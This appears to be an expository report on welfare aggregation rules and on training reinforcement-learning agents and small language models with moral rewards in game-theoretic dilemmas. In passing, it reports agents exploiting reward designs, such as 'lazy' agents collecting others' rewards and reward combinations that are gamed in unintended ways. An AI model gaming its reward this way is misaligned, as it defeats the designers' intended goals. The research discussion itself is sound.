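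Like maximising the expected minimum, the ex-post rule can go against everyone's interests. Both parties expect 5 from the toss and 4 from the sure option, yet the rule picks the sure option. This can happen even when only one person is affected. Nebel's *Priority, Not Equality* discusses a choice between a sure 49 for Ann and an even chance of 0 or slightly more than 98. The gamble is in Ann's expected interest, but if $f$ is the square root, an ex-post agent refuses it unless the better result is above 196. Nobody else is involved, so it is hard to see how concern for the worse off could justify overruling her interests. Many prioritarians accept this result because they think a very bad outcome for Ann matters more than her expected payoff reflects.

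Toby Ord's counterexample, which Alexandrie discusses, is more troubling. One option gives two people payoffs of (4, 4) or (100, 100) with equal probability, and the other gives them (36, 49) for certain. The gamble has a higher expected payoff for both people and guarantees equality. An ex-post agent that maximises the expected sum of the square roots of payoffs still prefers (36, 49), by 13 to 12.

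The ex-ante rule respects people's expectations in all these cases, and it gives weight to the fairness of chances, as Diamond wanted. But it can choose something that is sure to turn out worse. Suppose the agent can give two parties (10, 1), or toss a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9). The product of expected payoffs is 25 for the toss and 10 for the sure option, so the rule chooses the toss. Yet either result of the toss is worse than (10, 1) by the sum, the product and every prioritarian function. *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative leaning utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a preference of this kind seems "perverse". It replies that the person with no chance of the larger share can complain of unfairness, while the other person can complain only of a smaller benefit. That justifies giving up something for a fair toss, but here the agent gives up too much.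 It would still choose the toss if the larger share in the toss fell from 9 to 5.4.

The ex-ante rule also has a problem when the agent chooses after the coin lands, as Gustafsson (2021) shows in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. With the numbers above, the agent chooses between (9, 1) and (4, 4) after heads, and between (1, 9) and (4, 4) after tails. No uncertainty remains at either point, so it picks (4, 4) both times. Each party's expected payoff at the start is therefore 4, when a plan of always choosing the unequal option would have made it 5. The rule was supposed to avoid results like this, which are worse for everyone in expectation.

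An agent could make a plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that the choice of starting moment is arbitrary. If each agent plans from its own first choice, two agents who face the two choices separately will both pick (4, 4). If everyone plans from the beginning of time, it is unclear what people who might never have existed could expect. A designer can declare that planning starts when the system goes into use, but that doesn't help when different systems make the two choices.

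Alexandrie draws attention to a third rule. In each state, it finds the equal payoff that would be just as good as the actual distribution, and then it averages these over the states. Since a p-mean is exactly that equal payoff, this is what Fan and colleagues maximise, whereas Park and colleagues use the ex-post rule. With $g = 1$, the equal payoff is the square root of the product for two people, and the three rules give these results:

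| Priority applies to | Toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9), or sure (4, 4) | Toss between (4, 4) and (100, 100), or sure (36, 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs | Toss | Toss |
| Realised payoffs, summing logarithms | Sure | Sure |
| Realised payoffs, averaging the equal equivalent | Sure | Toss |

The third rule handles Ord's case well, and it is neutral about risk when there is only one person. But it is not separable when there is risk. Suppose Ann can have 49 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 100. If she is the only person, the rule ranks the gamble higher, by 52 to 49. If Bob has 36 in every case, it ranks the sure option higher, by 42 to 36, although the choice makes no difference to him. Alexandrie argues that the conditions prioritarians must give up to adopt this rule are not essential to their view. Still, separability was one of the main attractions of giving priority to the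 worse off without caring about equality, and it is odd to keep it only for choices without risk.

The dispute matters less when the same parties face many similar choices and their payoffs accumulate. After 100 tosses, each party has about 500, compared with 400 from the sure option, so the toss gives higher expected and realised totals. Kim and colleagues describe expected payoffs as more suitable when a policy runs many times. But an agent that applied the product to each round separately would choose (4, 4) every time, and both parties would end up with about a fifth less. For a single high-stakes choice, I would put more weight on results than on chances, since one party ends up with only 1. But the rescue example shows that this can mean abandoning somebody who had a claim to a chance.

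### Floors under the sum

A welfare floor is a minimum that everyone must get before the agent maximises the sum. It protects the worst off without any exchange rate. Among A, B and C, the agent chooses A with a floor of 1, B with a floor of 3 and C with a floor of 4. None meets a floor of 6, so the designer also needs a rule for that case, such as maximising the lowest payoff.

A floor is easier to explain to the people affected than a value of $g$, because it is the least they will get. But it gives no priority to anyone above it. With a floor of 3, the agent prefers (15, 3, 3) to B because the total is 21 instead of 20, even though the second party gets 4 less. The objection about the penny and the billion dollars also applies again just below the floor, where the agent rejects (1000, 1000, 2.99) in favour of B.

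A welfare floor can have the same effect as extra weight on the third party's payoff. Suppose the agent makes many decisions and can follow A in some and B in others. Moving from A to B lowers the total by 3 units and gives the third party 2, so the total falls by 1.5 for each unit that party gains. To meet a floor of 2, the agent follows each policy half the time, for an average total of 21.5. Without a floor, it would be equally willing to do this if the third party's payoff counted 2.5 times, since A and B would then both score 24.5. The floor therefore has the same effect as an extra weight of 1.5. Between B and C, the total falls by 2.5 for each unit the third party gains, so a higher floor implies a larger extra weight.

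*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), proves a general version of this result for AI systems that choose between pairs of options, such as two replies to a user. In their model, a person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of its features, and the system's own weights on those features determine how often it picks each option. A person's welfare is the utility they gain compared with a random choice between the two. If the first option gives Ann 2 more utility than the second and gives Bob 1 less, and the system picks it 90% of the time, Ann's welfare is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 and Bob's is −0.4.

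The next step is to summarise the system's behaviour in one vector, its "impact". Each pair of options contributes the difference in their features, multiplied by the probability of picking the first option minus one half. The impact is the average of these contributions over all the pairs the system will face. A person's welfare is the sum, over all features, of their weight on each feature times the impact on it. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. Maximising total welfare means finding the point of that shape furthest in the direction of people's average weights, and each welfare floor cuts off part of the shape along a straight line or plane.

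With floors in place, the best system maximises a weighted sum in which person $n$ has weight $w_n + \eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero unless person $n$ is exactly at their floor, and it equals the rate at which total welfare falls as that floor rises. A designer can therefore set the floors first and then use $\eta_n$ to see how much total welfare would be lost by raising each one slightly. The designer could require that nobody do worse than under random choice, or that nobody lose more than a set fraction of the most they could gain. Neither requirement needs a common unit of welfare, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change whether it holds, but maximising the total subject to those floors still does.

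The same method allows softer limits, such as a "public spirit" constraint, under which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough. If $s$ is the degree of public spirit, from 0 to 1, a person's loss multiplied by $1-s$ must not exceed the average gain multiplied by $s$. Starting from C, the agent must stay there if $s$ is below about 0.55. Above that, it may move to B, which lowers the third party's payoff by 2 and raises the average by 1.67, and from 0.6 it may move to A. Unlike a floor, this constraint does not guarantee anyone a minimum, because a large enough benefit to others can justify any loss.

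### What floors change in practice

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare floors with the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people pick the better of two replies and developers pool the answers without recording who gave them. They prove that, in their model, this training gives everyone the same expected welfare as picking a labeller at random for each new pair of replies and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. The result holds because, once training converges, the system's choices match the pooled labels on average for every feature, and each person's expected welfare depends only on those averages.

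Pooled training can therefore give very different results from maximising the sum. Suppose 60 people prefer the first reply by 1 unit each, 40 prefer the second by 5 units each, and everyone always labels the reply they prefer as better. The sum favours the second reply, by 200 to 60. Compared with choosing at random, always picking the second reply raises total welfare by 70, while the pooled system, which picks the first reply 60% of the time, lowers it by 14. This happens because the labels record which reply people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

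Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices in four areas: kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems and replies from language models. The language model dataset covered 2,387 annotators and used 15 features that the researchers extracted from the text of the replies. They estimated each person's weights from their choices and computed everyone's welfare under each method.

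Maximising the sum left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than random choice would have. So did pooled training and a "random dictatorship", which follows the wishes of one randomly chosen person at a time. Welfare floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of annotators. If one of them left the dataset, the system could drop that person's floor and everyone else would gain. Whoever decides who takes part therefore has a reason to exclude the very people the floors protect.

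The random dictatorship lost 16% of the highest possible total for kidneys, 26% for language-model replies, 31% for food and 42% for trolley problems. The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. These figures also suggest how much of the total pooled training loses when labels are consistent, since it is then equivalent to the random dictatorship if everyone labels the same share of the questions. They do not measure how much welfare floors would reduce the total.

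All of these results are based on estimated preferences, and the estimates vary in quality. On choices held back for testing, the linear model predicted 88% correctly for kidneys and 75% for language-model replies, but only 60% for trolley problems, where its probabilities were less accurate than giving both options 50% every time. Adding squared features clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys, where it hardly changed anyone's welfare. A floor guarantees a person a minimum according to the preferences the system attributes to them. When those preferences are estimated from a few dozen noisy choices, the model may have got them wrong for some of the people whose floors reduce the total payoff most.

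## Agents trained on moral rewards in two-player games

The simplest setting for training an agent on a moral criterion is a two-player game in which each player chooses between two moves. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tennant and colleagues use, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The table shows the agent's better move under each criterion, given its partner's move. Each heading lists the payoffs if the agent cooperates, then the payoffs if it defects, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair.

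| The agent maximises | Partner cooperates: (3, 3) or (4, 1) | Partner defects: (1, 4) or (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Defect (4 to 3) | Defect (2 to 1) |
| Sum | Cooperate (6 to 5) | Cooperate (5 to 4) |
| Lowest payoff | Cooperate (3 to 1) | Defect (2 to 1) |
| Product | Cooperate (9 to 4) | Tie (4 to 4) |
| Equality | Cooperate (gap of 0, not 3) | Defect (gap of 0, not 3) |

All four moral criteria favour cooperating with a cooperator, so they differ only in how to treat a defector. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, which increases the total but widens the gap between them. The tie under the product criterion depends on these particular payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0, as in the version at the start of this report, and two defectors get 1 each, the product is 1 if the agent defects and 0 if it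 cooperates, so this criterion favours defecting.

An agent that maximises the sum one round at a time therefore gets 1 in every round against a partner that always defects, and the partner gets 4. If the partner will never change, the agent is right by its own criterion, since defecting too would lower the total from 5 to 4. But partners often react, and an agent that cares only about the total can still have reason to punish if it can foresee the effect. Suppose that a few rounds of defection would persuade the partner to cooperate from then on. Each round of punishment lowers the total by 1 (from 5 to 4), and each later round of cooperation raises it by 1 (from 5 to 6). An agent that values each round at 90% of the one before should be willing to punish for up to six rounds.

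A selfish partner may well cooperate with an agent that retaliates against defection. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes that mutual cooperation can be the best strategy for a sufficiently patient player when the game has no known end. Suppose the agent plays tit for tat, which means copying the partner's previous move. The partner can cooperate and get 3 in every round, or keep defecting and get 4 once and 2 from then on. Cooperating is better if the partner values the next round at more than half of the present one. Against an agent that cooperates unconditionally, the partner does better by defecting, because it gets 4 in every round instead of 3.

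Ordinary reinforcement learning does not easily produce this kind of foresight, because it treats the partner as part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this assumption holds if the partner's behaviour is fixed but not if the partner is also learning.

### When exploitation raises the total

The criteria differ on how to respond to a defector, but mutual cooperation satisfies all of them. They would also differ on which outcome is best if a lone defector got 8 instead of 4. Exploitation would then give (8, 1), while mutual cooperation would still give (3, 3). The sum is higher under exploitation, by 9 to 6, but cooperation is better by maximin, equality and, narrowly, the product of the payoffs (9 to 8).

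If the game repeats, the players can do better by taking turns, so that each gets 8 in one round and 1 in the next. Both then average 4.5 per round. The total per round is 9, the lower average is 4.5, the product of the averages is about 20, and the players' averages are equal. Every criterion ranks this at least as high as any other outcome the players can reach.

Maximising the lowest payoff favours taking turns only if the criterion applies to payoffs over many rounds. An agent rewarded with the lowest payoff in each round gets 1 per round from taking turns and 3 from mutual cooperation, so it will learn to cooperate, and both players will earn a third less than they would by taking turns. An agent rewarded with the sum gets 9 per round whether the players take turns or the same one exploits the other every time, so it has no incentive to share the advantage.

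### Six learners in three games

The 2023 study by Tennant and colleagues is the natural starting point for the experimental work, because it set agents with different moral rewards to learn against one another. It used three games, with these payoffs:

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
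| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma somebody has to do an unpleasant job, and both players do worst if nobody does it. In the Stag Hunt two hunters can catch a stag together, but each may settle for a hare because they don't trust the other to turn up. A selfish player has two motives to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed (getting 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates) and fear (getting 2 instead of 1 if the other defects), while only greed applies in the Volunteer's Dilemma and only fear in the Stag Hunt.

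There were six types of agent. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the players' payoffs in a round, their rewards were:

- Selfish: the agent's own payoff, $x_1$.
- Utilitarian: the sum, $x_1 + x_2$.
- Deontological: −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Equality: $1 - \dfrac{|x_1 - x_2|}{x_1 + x_2}$, which is 1 when the payoffs are equal.
- Kindness: 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
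- Mixed: half of the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating.

Tennant and colleagues class the last three as virtue ethics because the motive comes from the agent's own values instead of a social norm. They acknowledge that these are simplified versions of the theories. The "kind" agent, for example, is rewarded simply for choosing to cooperate.

Each agent kept a table of estimates of the long-run reward from each move, given both players' previous moves. It began by moving at random and gradually shifted to whichever move had the higher estimate, until it no longer moved at random. Every pairing played 10,000 rounds of each game, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The percentages below are shares of those 100 runs, measured at the end of learning.

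In the Prisoner's Dilemma the selfish agent learned to defect against everybody. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents never defected against anybody. They did well with one another, and the selfish agent exploited them on every run. The equality agent held its own against the selfish one, since both defected, but it also exploited the four cooperative types on 15–20% of runs. The other games produced less clear-cut results:

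| Game | Selfish agent exploits one of the four cooperative types | Selfish agent and one of those four both cooperate | Two equality agents both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 56–57% | over 40% | 40% |
| Stag Hunt | up to 43% | over 55% | 48% |

The first two columns probably don't show how far each game encourages selfish agents to behave well. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent does best by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma (5 to 4) and by cooperating in the Stag Hunt (5 to 4), but it did each of these only a little more than half the time. The random phase at the start is a likely reason. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 on average in both games, so the agent's early experience favours neither move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against such a partner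 earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 2. When the selfish agent played the Stag Hunt against a program that cooperated from the first round, it learned to cooperate.

Tennant and colleagues also added up the total payoff, the lower payoff and an equality score over all the rounds. The utilitarian agent achieved higher totals than the selfish and equality agents, but the deontological, kindness and mixed agents did just as well. Their results were bound to match once they had all learned to cooperate, because mutual cooperation is best by every measure in all three games. The experiment is good evidence about which rewards leave an agent open to exploitation, but it can't show what happens when the criteria favour different outcomes, as they do with payoffs of (8, 1).

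The rewards did differ in how easily agents learned from them. According to the appendix of *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023), results changed when the agents explored little from the start, choosing at random only 5% of the time. Utilitarian agents playing each other then reached each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of runs, because they got stuck on whatever had worked early on. Deontological and kindness agents still learned to cooperate. They are rewarded for their moves, and such rewards depend much less on what the partner does than the utilitarian reward for results.

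### Why the equality agent defects

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality reward is 1 when both players cooperate or both defect, since their payoffs are then equal, and 0.4 when only one defects. The agent is therefore rewarded for matching its partner's move and gets the same reward for payoffs of (3, 3) as for (2, 2), which is a simple case of the levelling-down problem.

The equality agent also exploited cooperative partners, which earned it a reward of 0.4 when it could have had 1. To find out why, the researchers looked at its last 20 moves against a utilitarian partner. It alternated between cooperating and defecting on 11% of runs and defected every time on 9%. They suggest that the agent had not finished learning. When they extended the games from 10,000 rounds to 50,000, it settled on full cooperation on every run.

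The reward formula helps explain why this took so long. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both give the equality agent an average reward of 0.7, so it learns nothing useful until the partner becomes predictable. At 10,000 rounds, the agent trained on equality produced less equality than the other moral agents did.

Longer training doesn't remove the indifference. Against tit for tat, the equality agent ended in mutual defection in half the runs, and its reward gave it no reason to change. The same feature also helps the agent defend itself. Against a program that always defected, it defected too, while the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents went on cooperating.

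An agent that weighted equality and kindness equally behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent, so the mixture did not keep the equality agent's defence against defectors while removing its indifference. Let $\beta$ be the weight on equality and $1-\beta$ the weight on kindness. Against a defector, cooperating gives a reward of $0.4\beta + (1-\beta)$ and defecting gives $\beta$, so the agent should defend itself only if $\beta$ is above 0.625, and the mixed agent's was 0.5. In practice $\beta$ had to be above 0.8, and the agent then behaved like a pure equality agent, with the same faults.

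In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) found a similar indifference in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of 1, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and responders chose the least they would accept from the same three amounts. Each player learned from its own payoff and from a fairness reward, which it received whenever the two payoffs were equal.

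When agents were rewarded only for fairness, proposers always offered half, and responders chose all three minimum acceptable offers about equally often, including 0.8, which made them reject an even split. Rejection was just as fair as acceptance because it left both players with zero.

With both rewards, responders behaved less predictably. As the weight on fairness grew, they first insisted on half, then mostly became willing to accept 0.3, and then insisted on half again. Zhang and colleagues describe the middle phase as forgiving. The scores can explain the second change. With a fairness reward of 0.2 and equal weights, accepting an offer of 0.3 scores 0.15, while rejecting it scores 0.10 because both players then get nothing, which counts as fair. If fairness has a weight of 0.8, accepting scores 0.06 and rejecting scores 0.16, so the responder prefers that both get nothing.

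The 2023 study did not train an agent on the lower of the two players' payoffs, but *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) lists this as a possible reward, under the heading of Rawls's veil of ignorance. It looks promising for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reward would be 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 otherwise, so the agent would cooperate with cooperators, defect against defectors and prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Against a random partner, cooperating would earn 2 on average and defecting 1.5, so the random phase would also steer the agent towards cooperation.

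### Duties as penalties

The 2023 deontological agent's only reward was a penalty for defecting against a cooperator, so a penalty of any size would have given it a reason to cooperate with one. The size matters when the agent also receives its own payoff from the game. Defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3, so with a penalty of 0.5, defecting is still better by 3.5 to 3. If only the present round matters, cooperating gives the higher reward only when the penalty is above 1.

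The penalty needed to deter betrayal depends on how much the agent could gain from it. It must be above 2 if a lone defector gets 5, and above 5 if a lone defector gets 8. The Stag Hunt needs no penalty, since betraying a cooperator there lowers the agent's own payoff. If a designer fixes the penalty at 5, the agent will still betray a cooperator whenever doing so gains it more than 5, whereas a duty in the deontological sense is supposed to hold however much one could gain by breaking it.

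Another way is to prevent the agent from choosing forbidden actions. Tennant and colleagues describe a "normative supervisor", a program that checks the agent's possible actions against a set of norms and passes on only the permitted ones. The agent then can't violate a norm for a higher payoff. But someone has to write the norms beforehand in terms the program can check, and two norms may conflict. When no action satisfies every norm, the supervisor in their example falls back on a looser set of actions.

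Penalising one kind of act also gives an agent no guidance on other acts. The deontological agent is penalised only for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, so against a defector its reward is 0 whatever it does. It defended itself in half the runs against a program that always defected, which the researchers attribute to the reward letting it move at random. Against the selfish learner, it always cooperated and lost out, although its reward there was also the same for either move. Tennant and colleagues mention a norm of punishing defectors as an option for future work.

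### The same rewards in a language model

In 2025 the three researchers applied their method to Gemma2-2b-it, a language model with about two billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model read a description of the Prisoner's Dilemma and answered with one of two labels standing for the moves. The researchers then trained versions of the model by reinforcement learning. Some were rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, some were penalised for defecting against a cooperator, and some received that penalty combined with their own payoff. Their partners included fixed strategies and other learners.

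Another experiment tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. A model first trained on its own payoff learned a selfish strategy, then unlearned it after switching to a moral reward. This case is more realistic for developers, who will usually start from a model that already has some learned behaviours.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other two-player games. They say the results offer some evidence that moral strategies carry over from one game to another. But the utilitarian model carried over cooperation rather than the goal of maximising total payoff, and it kept cooperating even where this lowered the total.

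This is unsurprising given the training game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating raises the total whatever the partner does. A model that always cooperates therefore earns the same utilitarian reward as one that works out the total and maximises it, and training cannot distinguish them. If a new game gave two cooperators 1 each and two defectors 4 each, a model that maximises the total would defect when it expected its partner to defect, while a model that has learned to cooperate would still cooperate. One remedy is to train on a mixture of games in which cooperating sometimes raises the total and sometimes lowers it, so that a model that always cooperates loses reward.

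Training on two labels also made the models more likely to give those labels as answers to unrelated questions in a similar format, so some of what they learned was about the labels rather than morality.

Other researchers have since tried different ways of getting a criterion into a language model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the moves that maximise a selfish utility function and those that maximise a moral one, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate them instead of having it learn by trial and error. The moral function comes from an economic theory called *homo moralis*. In the theory's basic form, an agent gives weight $1-\kappa$ to its own payoff and weight $\kappa$ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted in the same way, which is closer to Kant's reasoning than to Bentham's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, its utility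 is 3 from cooperating with a cooperator and $4(1-\kappa) + 2\kappa$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $\kappa$ is above one half. The threshold is the same against a defector. An agent with a high $\kappa$ therefore behaves like one that maximises the sum, and is just as easy to exploit.

The models in *MoralReason* learned from written moral dilemmas instead of games. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the utilitarian and deontological models both shifted clearly towards their own frameworks. The deontological model still scored 0.265 for agreement with utilitarianism, compared with 0.079 for virtue ethics. Some overlap is expected because the theories often recommend the same action. Training for virtue ethics worked less well and remains an open problem. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models of up to 27 billion parameters with rewards of this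 type and found that their moral choices held up better against prompts that assigned them an unethical persona. However, the largest model became about 11 percentage points less accurate on a standard test of ethical judgement.

### Objections to morality as a reward

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to turning a moral theory into a number for the agent to maximise. They argue that combining several moral considerations into a single reward hides the trade-offs between them and encourages the agent to score well in ways nobody intended. They also object to expressing duties as fixed rules, because such rules tend to fail in ambiguous or changing situations.

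The first complaint applies fairly to the mixed agent. Its weights of 0.5 on equality and 0.5 on kindness let every defector win, but they sound like a compromise, and the problem shows only when one works through the payoffs. Ghasemi and Crowley would keep the rewards separate so that the designer can see which combinations are achievable before choosing one. The designer still has to choose, though, and they leave open whether all moral guidance must in the end be reduced to one reward.

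They instead think of virtues as stable dispositions. An honest agent should remain honest when its partner changes or when dishonesty starts to bring a higher payoff, and they propose testing agents by changing the partner and the payoffs. This would be a much better test of virtue than the kindness reward, which measures only how often an agent cooperates. They also discuss a method that penalises an agent for departing from a model pattern of virtuous behaviour. The strength of this penalty is adjustable, so a large enough payoff can outweigh it, just as it can outweigh a penalty for breaking a duty.

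A stable disposition is not necessarily a good one, however. The utilitarian language model passed a test of stability when it went on cooperating after the researchers changed the game, but its disposition was wrong by the standard of total payoff. A test of dispositions has to include cases in which a good agent would change its behaviour, and identifying those cases requires a view about outcomes, duties or something else besides stability.

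### Cooperating without becoming a victim

In the experiments so far, the agents that cooperate reliably are easy to exploit, and the ones that defend themselves are selfish or indifferent between good and bad outcomes. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) address this problem by changing how the agent learns while keeping its own payoff as the objective.

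The researchers first confirmed that ordinary training, in which each model maximises its own payoff, leads to the greedy result. Several open language models trained against copies of themselves reached it in all three games. The games included a Prisoner's Dilemma with its name removed and the moves relabelled A and B, so that the models couldn't rely on having read about it.

In another game, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players ask for what they want. If they ask for more of an item than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests. Suppose there is one hat, worth 10 to the first player and 1 to the second, and one ball, worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second. If each asks only for the item they value more, they get 10 each. If both ask for everything, they get 5.5 each. If only one asks for everything,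 that player gets 10.5 and the other gets 5. So this is another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the total is highest when players leave each item to whoever values it more.

Piche and colleagues describe a variant of ordinary training that uses the utilitarian reward, giving every agent the sum of all rewards. They note that other rational agents will exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally. Their preferred method, Advantage Alignment, reinforces moves that help the partner at each step if the agent has lately done better than it could have expected, and discourages them if it has done worse. The formula follows from an assumption about how a learning partner will respond, whereas the one-round utilitarian agent did not anticipate its partner's response.

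Agents trained in this way cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners. The researchers then stopped training one of them and let an ordinary selfish learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation, which is consistent with the calculation for tit for tat. The method requires access to the partner's rewards during training, but not once the agent is in use.

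This handles exploitation better than any of the 2023 moral rewards, and it produces high total payoffs even though the agent's objective is still only its own payoff. It doesn't fully replace a moral criterion, because the partner's gains matter to the agent only because the partner can respond. That objective doesn't protect someone who can neither reward nor punish the agent, such as a patient waiting for it to allocate a bed. A reward that includes the patient's payoff at least gives the agent a reason to help.

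## Many agents sharing a resource over time

Designers who train a group of agents together often reward each one with a mix of its own payoff and the group's welfare:

$$u_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha W$$

If $W$ is the sum of payoffs, agent $i$'s own payoff has weight 1 and every other agent's has weight $\alpha$. The agent is selfish when $\alpha = 0$, and when $\alpha = 1$ every agent's reward is the total payoff.

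### How much weight cooperation needs

In game theorists' notation for a two-player social dilemma, each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (for temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (the sucker's payoff). Tennant and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with $T = 4$, $R = 3$, $P = 2$ and $S = 1$.

Suppose that both players cooperate and $W$ is the sum. Each has a reward of $R + \alpha R$, and a player who switches to defecting gets $T + \alpha S$ instead. Cooperation is stable if switching doesn't pay:

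$$R + \alpha R \ge T + \alpha S, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

The numerator is what the defector gains and the denominator is what the partner loses. Here the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, so $\alpha$ must be at least 0.5.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace every payoff with its logarithm, which turns the group's welfare into Nash welfare. The same steps then give

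$$\alpha \ge \frac{\log (T/R)}{\log (R/S)}$$

which is about 0.26 for these payoffs. The threshold is lower because defecting raises one payoff by a third and cuts the other by two thirds, and logarithms compare proportions.

The lower threshold is a limited advantage because it only sustains cooperation once both players cooperate. Against a defector, an agent trained on the sum prefers to cooperate if $S + \alpha T \ge P + \alpha P$, which again requires an $\alpha$ of at least 0.5. An agent trained on logarithms needs an $\alpha$ of at least 1. For two such agents, mutual defection is therefore also stable when $\alpha$ is between 0.26 and 1, since neither gains by cooperating alone.

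The logarithmic threshold also depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff raises it from 0.26 to 0.44, but the threshold for the sum stays at 0.5. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proves in general that adding a constant to every payoff leaves the sum's threshold unchanged. The paper adds a multiple of the total to each player's full payoff, so the same threshold is 1 on its scale. If a lone defector gets 8, the sum's threshold is 2.5 and no permitted weight is enough, because exploitation yields a higher total than mutual cooperation. The logarithmic threshold in that case is 0.89.

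Apt and Schäfer also cover larger groups. In a public goods game, each of $n$ players can pay into a fund, which multiplies the money by $c$ and shares it out equally. Converted to the scale used here, the threshold for the sum is $(n-c)/(c(n-1))$. If the fund triples the money, the threshold is 0.11 for four players, 0.22 for seven and 0.33 for a hundred.

When players draw on a common resource and can vary how much they take, no weight $\alpha$ below 1 makes the best total exactly stable. At that point, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total, so even a slightly selfish agent will do it. But agents with a weight well below 1 can still come close to the best total. Suppose each unit that seven agents take is worth $1 - X$, where $X$ is the combined amount they take. Selfish agents get 44% of the best total, and agents with $\alpha = 0.5$ get 93%.

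### The river and the orchard

These calculations assume that agents already know what each move leads to. In most shared environments, they have to learn long sequences of actions whose benefits arrive much later. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game with this difficulty that has become a standard test. Agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if the water that feeds the orchard is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the water. An agent can't clean and pick at the same time, so each does best if the others clean.

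Hughes and colleagues decided against rewarding agents with the group's total, partly because this tends to produce "lazy" agents, which do nothing and collect the reward that others earn. They used a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt instead:

$$u_i = x_i - \frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

The number $a$ sets the penalty for having less than others (a crude model of envy), and $b$ sets the penalty for having more (guilt). The strongest results came with $a = 5$ and $b = 0.05$. If one of five agents has 10 apples and the others have 2 each, the penalty is 0.4 for the richest agent and 10 for each of the others. Since agents pick apples at different moments, the formula compares running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

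In the river game, groups of five guilty agents reached a high total payoff, with two of them cleaning consistently. Envy didn't help there, but it did in a second game, Harvest, where agents must leave some apples unpicked so that more can grow. Agents in both games could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to police the other four, but the fines destroyed a large part of what the group had gained.

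The most informative test delayed the penalties for inequality, and their benefit disappeared. This suggests that guilt and envy helped mainly by giving an agent an immediate signal that its behaviour would hurt the group later. Equality was therefore useful for learning to reach a high total, whatever its merits as a goal. Agents with the guilt penalty were easy to exploit, and the method worked only if most of the group had it.

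Later researchers went back to including the group's welfare directly in the reward. Xu and colleagues did so partly because many fairness rewards are calculated separately for each moment and don't reflect how agents fare over a whole episode.

### 120 apples against 40

Xu and colleagues put seven agents in the river game, which they call CleanUp, and gave each its own neural networks. Episodes lasted 100 steps. Agents started in random places and could see only the squares around them. One group trained to maximise the sum of its payoffs and another to maximise the product, both with $\alpha = 1$, so all seven agents in a group had the same objective.

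The group trained on the product was picking about 120 apples per episode by the end, fairly evenly divided. The group trained on the sum levelled off near 40. Only two of its agents learned to pick apples, while the other five cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. (With seven agents it would be 0.71 if two shared all the apples equally and 0.86 if one took everything.)

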